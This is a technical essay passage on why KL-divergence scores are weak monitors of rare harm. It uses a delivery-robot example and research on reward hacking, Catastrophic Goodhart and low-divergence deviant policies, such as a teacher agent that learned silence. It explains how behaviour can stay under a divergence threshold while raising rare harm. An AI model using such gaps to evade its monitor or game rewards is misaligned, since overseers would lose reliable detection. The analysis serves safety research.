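At 0.023 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows any event's probability to rise by up to about 0.11. This limit is nearly exact for an event that used to happen half the time, but about 33 times larger than the true maximum rise for a one-in-a-million event. To guarantee a rise of at most 0.001 with this inequality, the engineer would need a divergence below 0.000002 nats. With three actions, a healthy robot's score averages 1/n nats over a window of n decisions, so sampling noise alone would push the average score above that level in any window shorter than 500,000 decisions, or about six days.

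The limits also depend on whether an observation is a single decision or a whole delivery. A ten-minute delivery contains 600 decisions. If the decisions are independent, 0.023 nats per decision adds up to 13.8 nats per delivery, which is the logarithm of a million. That is enough for an event that used to happen in one delivery in a million to happen in every delivery.

### Average harm

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality extends the argument from the probability of an event to the average amount of harm. Let h(x) be the harm that behaviour x causes. For every t > 0,

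E_p[h] ≤ (1/t) { D(p‖q) + ln E_q[exp(t·h)] }

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a short proof of the inequality for a finite number of outcomes. Let r(x) = q(x) exp(t·h(x))/Z, where Z = E_q[exp(t·h)] makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting r into the divergence gives D(p‖r) = D(p‖q) − t·E_p[h] + ln Z. Since D(p‖r) can't be negative, t·E_p[h] ≤ D(p‖q) + ln Z.

The engineer can choose the t that gives the lowest limit. If harm is normally distributed under the reference, with standard deviation σ, its average can rise by at most σ√(2D), which is 0.21 standard deviations at 0.023 nats. If harm is exponentially distributed, its average can rise by at most 23% at the same divergence.

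Both distributions are light-tailed, meaning that very large values are at least exponentially rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, large values become rare more slowly than any exponential, so E_q[exp(t·h)] is infinite for every positive t and the inequality gives no finite bound.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the problem is real and not just a weakness of the inequality. For any heavy-tailed reference, they construct a distribution with an arbitrarily high average and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. They pick a high cut-off t and raise the probability of exceeding it from its original value p to c/t, for a constant c. This adds at least about c to the average. The divergence is roughly (c/t) log(1/p), which approaches zero as t increases because log(1/p) grows more slowly than t in a heavy tail.

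Suppose the damage on a delivery exceeds x euros with probability 1/x³, for x ≥ 1. The average damage is then €1.50. Each change in the next table raises the probability of damage above a different cut-off and produces a divergence of 0.0059 nats.

| Cut-off | Probability under the reference | Probability now | Average damage now |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.10% | €1.65 |
| €10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.032% | €6.27 |
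| €1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.019% | €280 |

Real damage has a maximum, so its average can't grow without limit. But Kwa and colleagues treat a bounded quantity as effectively heavy-tailed if it can take large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" studies the KL penalty in language-model training, where the heavy-tailed quantity is the reward model's error. It shows that a language model can then earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to its reference and being no more useful than the reference. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The result describes wasted training more than danger. For average harm to grow without limit at a low divergence, harm itself must be heavy-tailed.

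Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. They then searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.026. They couldn't search every sequence, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

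### When the reference is a learned model

The reference can be a model that predicts what a trusted person would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that staying close to such a predictor doesn't ensure staying close to the person. Suppose a trusted operator never drives through a red light, but the predictor gives this a probability of 1%. The operator's divergence from the predictor is only 0.01 nats. A robot that runs 1% of red lights matches the predictor exactly and scores zero, although its divergence from the operator is infinite.

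Training doesn't remove this problem. It penalises a predictor heavily for giving too little probability to what the operator did, but only slightly for leaving some probability on things the operator would never do. A good predictor has to leave some, because the operator's behaviour in a new situation is uncertain.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised Bayesian predictor, one that considers every computable rule and gives more weight to rules with shorter programs. The argument has four steps:

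1. Take any rule that fits the operator's past behaviour.
2. Write a second rule that copies it until something new happens, such as the first snowfall, and then pursues the highest possible reward.
3. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first. Past data can't change this ratio, because both rules predict the same past.
4. A policy that follows the second rule therefore has a total divergence of at most about Δ bits from the predictor, however long it continues.

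If Δ is 20, the total is 13.9 nats, or 0.00016 nats per decision over a day of the delivery robot's decisions. Collecting more data barely helps, because simple events keep occurring for the first time.

Nobody can build this predictor, so Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on the language model Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive sentiment in a student's replies. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference. The agent had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

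With 20 nats of divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, which the sentiment model scored as neutral. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After those, Mixtral also predicted silence, so continuing added little divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher moved the conversation towards silence less reliably. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the untrained teacher above the 20-nat teacher in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat teacher in 85%.

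Longer conversations lowered the divergence per token, but silence stayed as common with the smaller budget and became more common with the larger one. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total divergence. The same advice applies to a window score, which is an average per decision. The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple for reasons other than maximising reward, so the result doesn't test the claim that the highest-reward policies tend to be simple. The silence was also unhelpful rather than dangerous.

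They propose a more pessimistic predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible rule assigns to it. If one rule assigns 0.7 to going and 0.3 to stopping, and another assigns 0.4 to going and 0.6 to stopping, the predictor assigns 0.4 to going and 0.3 to stopping. With the remaining probability of 0.3, the system asks a person for help. As long as the operator's true rule is among the plausible ones, the divergence from this predictor is at least as large as the divergence from the operator. Nobody has yet found a practical way to compute the predictor. In a monitor, it would probably also raise more false alarms in unfamiliar conditions, where plausible rules disagree most.

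These results show that serious harm is possible at a low divergence, but not that it is likely. A dirty sensor or a worn brake usually changes common behaviour too, and the changes it causes aren't selected to do the most harm while staying under a threshold. Training that rewards the wrong thing and penalises divergence does search for such changes. Someone who knows the reference distribution may also keep the score low on purpose.

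### When a high score is good news

An improvement in safety can produce a high score, just as harmless shifts in conditions can. Suppose the reference robot cuts corners dangerously in 5% of its decisions, and a software update eliminates this without changing the relative proportions of its other behaviours. The score is −ln 0.95, or 0.051 nats, which is more than twice the threshold. This is almost the same as the score for the robot that can no longer stop, and nearly nine times the score for the thousandfold increase in driving at pedestrians.

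The best policy may be far from the reference. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a COVID simulation to study reward hacking. In that simulation, the base policy earned a true reward of −12.26, while a policy trained directly on the true reward earned −2.65. A monitor that used the base policy as its reference would count this improvement as a deviation. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal has the same drawback, since preventing radically inhuman behaviour could also prevent superhuman performance.

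Conversely, a robot that never received the update would keep cutting corners and score zero, like the earlier robot that crossed the cycle lane every day.

### Weighting by severity and counting hazards

One reply is to give dangerous behaviour more weight. The engineer assigns each category a severity w(x) and computes

Σ w(x) { p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)] − p(x) + q(x) }

When every weight is 1, this is the ordinary KL divergence, because p and q each sum to one and the extra terms cancel. Those terms keep each category's contribution from being negative. If the engineer gives driving at a pedestrian a weight of 1,000, its thousandfold increase in frequency contributes 5.9 instead of 0.0059. Counting only categories that have become more common would avoid alarms about a hazard that has disappeared.

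Engineers often know that a collision is worse than an unnecessary stop, and weighting the score by severity takes this into account, while the ordinary score ignores it. But they can assign a high severity only to dangers they have thought of. Weighting also can't reveal an event that hasn't occurred in the window, so the 82% of windows without one would still look normal.

For a known hazard, counting occurrences is simpler. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the robot drives at a pedestrian detects the increase to one in a thousand in about 17 minutes on average. At the reference rate, it raises an alarm only once every 12 days, while the window score raises about four false alarms a day.

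If the event is a collision, the first count may come too late, so an engineer would rather count near misses. If near misses are 100 times as common as collisions and increase in proportion to them, the alarm comes after about ten seconds. This works only if the two increase together. It also takes a long time to show that events are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the robot would need about three million independent decisions without an event, or 35 days of continuous operation.

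### Divergences that punish large ratios

Another option is a divergence that gives more weight to large increases in rare behaviour. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(p‖q) = Σ p(x)²/q(x) − 1

When behaviour becomes 1,000 times as common, the KL divergence weights it by the logarithm of that ratio, 6.9, while the chi-squared divergence weights it by the ratio itself. The chi-squared divergence is therefore higher for the increase in driving at pedestrians (1.0) than for the dirty sensor (0.52). The KL divergence is higher for the dirty sensor (0.164 nats) than for the increase in driving at pedestrians (0.0059 nats).

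The chi-squared divergence also limits some heavy-tailed harm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, average harm h can rise by at most √(Var_q(h)·χ²), which is finite whenever h has a finite variance under the reference q. In the table of damage costs, the KL divergence is the same in every row, while the chi-squared divergence rises from 1 in the first row to about 100,000 in the second and 34 billion in the third.

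Laidlaw and colleagues use this property to guarantee an improvement in the true reward from measurements of a proxy. They assume that the two rewards have a correlation r in the states and actions that the base policy visits. Measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the true reward improves by at least

(1/r) [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

where χ² compares the two policies' occupancy measures. If r is 0.8, the proxy improves by one standard deviation and χ² is 1, the true reward improves by at least half a standard deviation. The guarantee disappears if χ² exceeds 2.8.

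In the experiments, the chi-squared penalty usually matched or beat the KL penalty, but penalizing occupancy measures instead of actions, as described earlier, often improved results more. In the glucose simulation, the true reward (in thousands) was −47.6 with a chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy and −48.9 with a KL penalty on the same measure. A KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, slightly worse than the base policy's −72.6. In the COVID simulation, a KL penalty on the states visited gave the best result.

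The Rényi divergence connects these measures. For an order α above 1, it is

D_α(p‖q) = [1/(α − 1)] ln Σ p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α)

It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio p/q as α grows. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, derive a limit on the probability of a rare event, which in the notation used here is

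ε ≤ [δ·exp(D_α(p‖q))]^((α−1)/α)

If an event has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference distribution and the Rényi divergence is 0.023 nats, the upper limit on the event's probability under the system's current behaviour is 0.10% at order α = 2 and 0.0004% at α = 10. As α grows, the limit approaches the event's reference probability, δ, times the largest ratio of any behaviour's current probability to its reference probability. So if no behaviour has more than doubled in probability, no event has either. Using the same divergence at both orders makes the higher order look somewhat better than it is, because the same change in behaviour gives a higher Rényi divergence at a higher order.

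*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies Rényi divergences to the problem that Kwa and colleagues found. It proves that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for a class of heavy tails that excludes power laws such as the damage example. The bound contains a constant that remains even at zero divergence, so it rules out unlimited growth in the average reward but doesn't show that a small divergence means a small change.

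They also trained a small language model on rewards made heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10. With the KL penalty, a stronger reward model's rating of the answers rose at first and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, it usually rose and levelled off. The same pattern appeared when they trained a model to find meaningless token sequences that a reward model scored highly. But they used the same penalty coefficient at every order, and the Rényi divergences they used are never smaller than the KL divergence, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

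A monitor's score for an action missing from the record depends on the reference probability the engineer assigns to it, as with the robot's first reversal. If the action appears once in 200 decisions, it adds 25 to the chi-squared score when that probability is 10⁻⁶ and 2,500 when it is 10⁻⁸. It adds 0.043 and 0.066 nats, respectively, to the KL divergence. The divergences most sensitive to rare dangers therefore depend most on probabilities that can't be established from the record.

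A system's design can sometimes limit the ratio. Suppose a planner samples 16 plans from a trusted policy and carries out the one with the highest reward. It can choose a harmful plan only if at least one of the 16 is harmful, so no harm becomes more than 16 times as likely as under the trusted policy. The KL divergence can reach 1.84 nats, 80 times the threshold, but a harm with a one-in-a-million chance under the trusted policy has less than a one-in-60,000 chance under the planner.

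### Adding safety rules

An explicit rule can act on a single decision, before any harm occurs. For example, a separate controller might brake whenever the distance to a pedestrian is less than the robot's stopping distance. The rule doesn't depend on a reference distribution, so it works the same way whether the situation arises once a year or once a minute. In RiskGate's example, too, a rule rather than the KL score stopped the fraud.

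Rules can limit the size of harm as well as its probability. A light robot with a speed limiter, for example, can do only limited damage. If harm has a maximum, Pinsker's inequality also limits its average, which at 0.023 nats can rise by at most 11% of that maximum. It would be a mistake to cap the recorded harm instead of the real harm. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with capped rewards, which would have no reason to take huge losses into account.

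The weakness of rules is that someone has to write them. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraining a reinforcement-learning policy only shifts the problem from designing a reward to specifying the constraints.

Combining a rule with a KL score can give a lower limit on the probability of unsafe behaviour than either gives alone. Suppose the braking rule stops 99% of the cases in which the robot drives at a pedestrian. If the true divergence is at most 0.023 nats, the probability that the robot drives at a pedestrian is at most 0.32% per decision, and the probability that it does so and the rule fails to stop it is at most 0.0032%. This calculation assumes that whatever makes the robot drive at pedestrians doesn't also disable the brake. A dirty sensor could do both, so the braking controller needs its own sensor.
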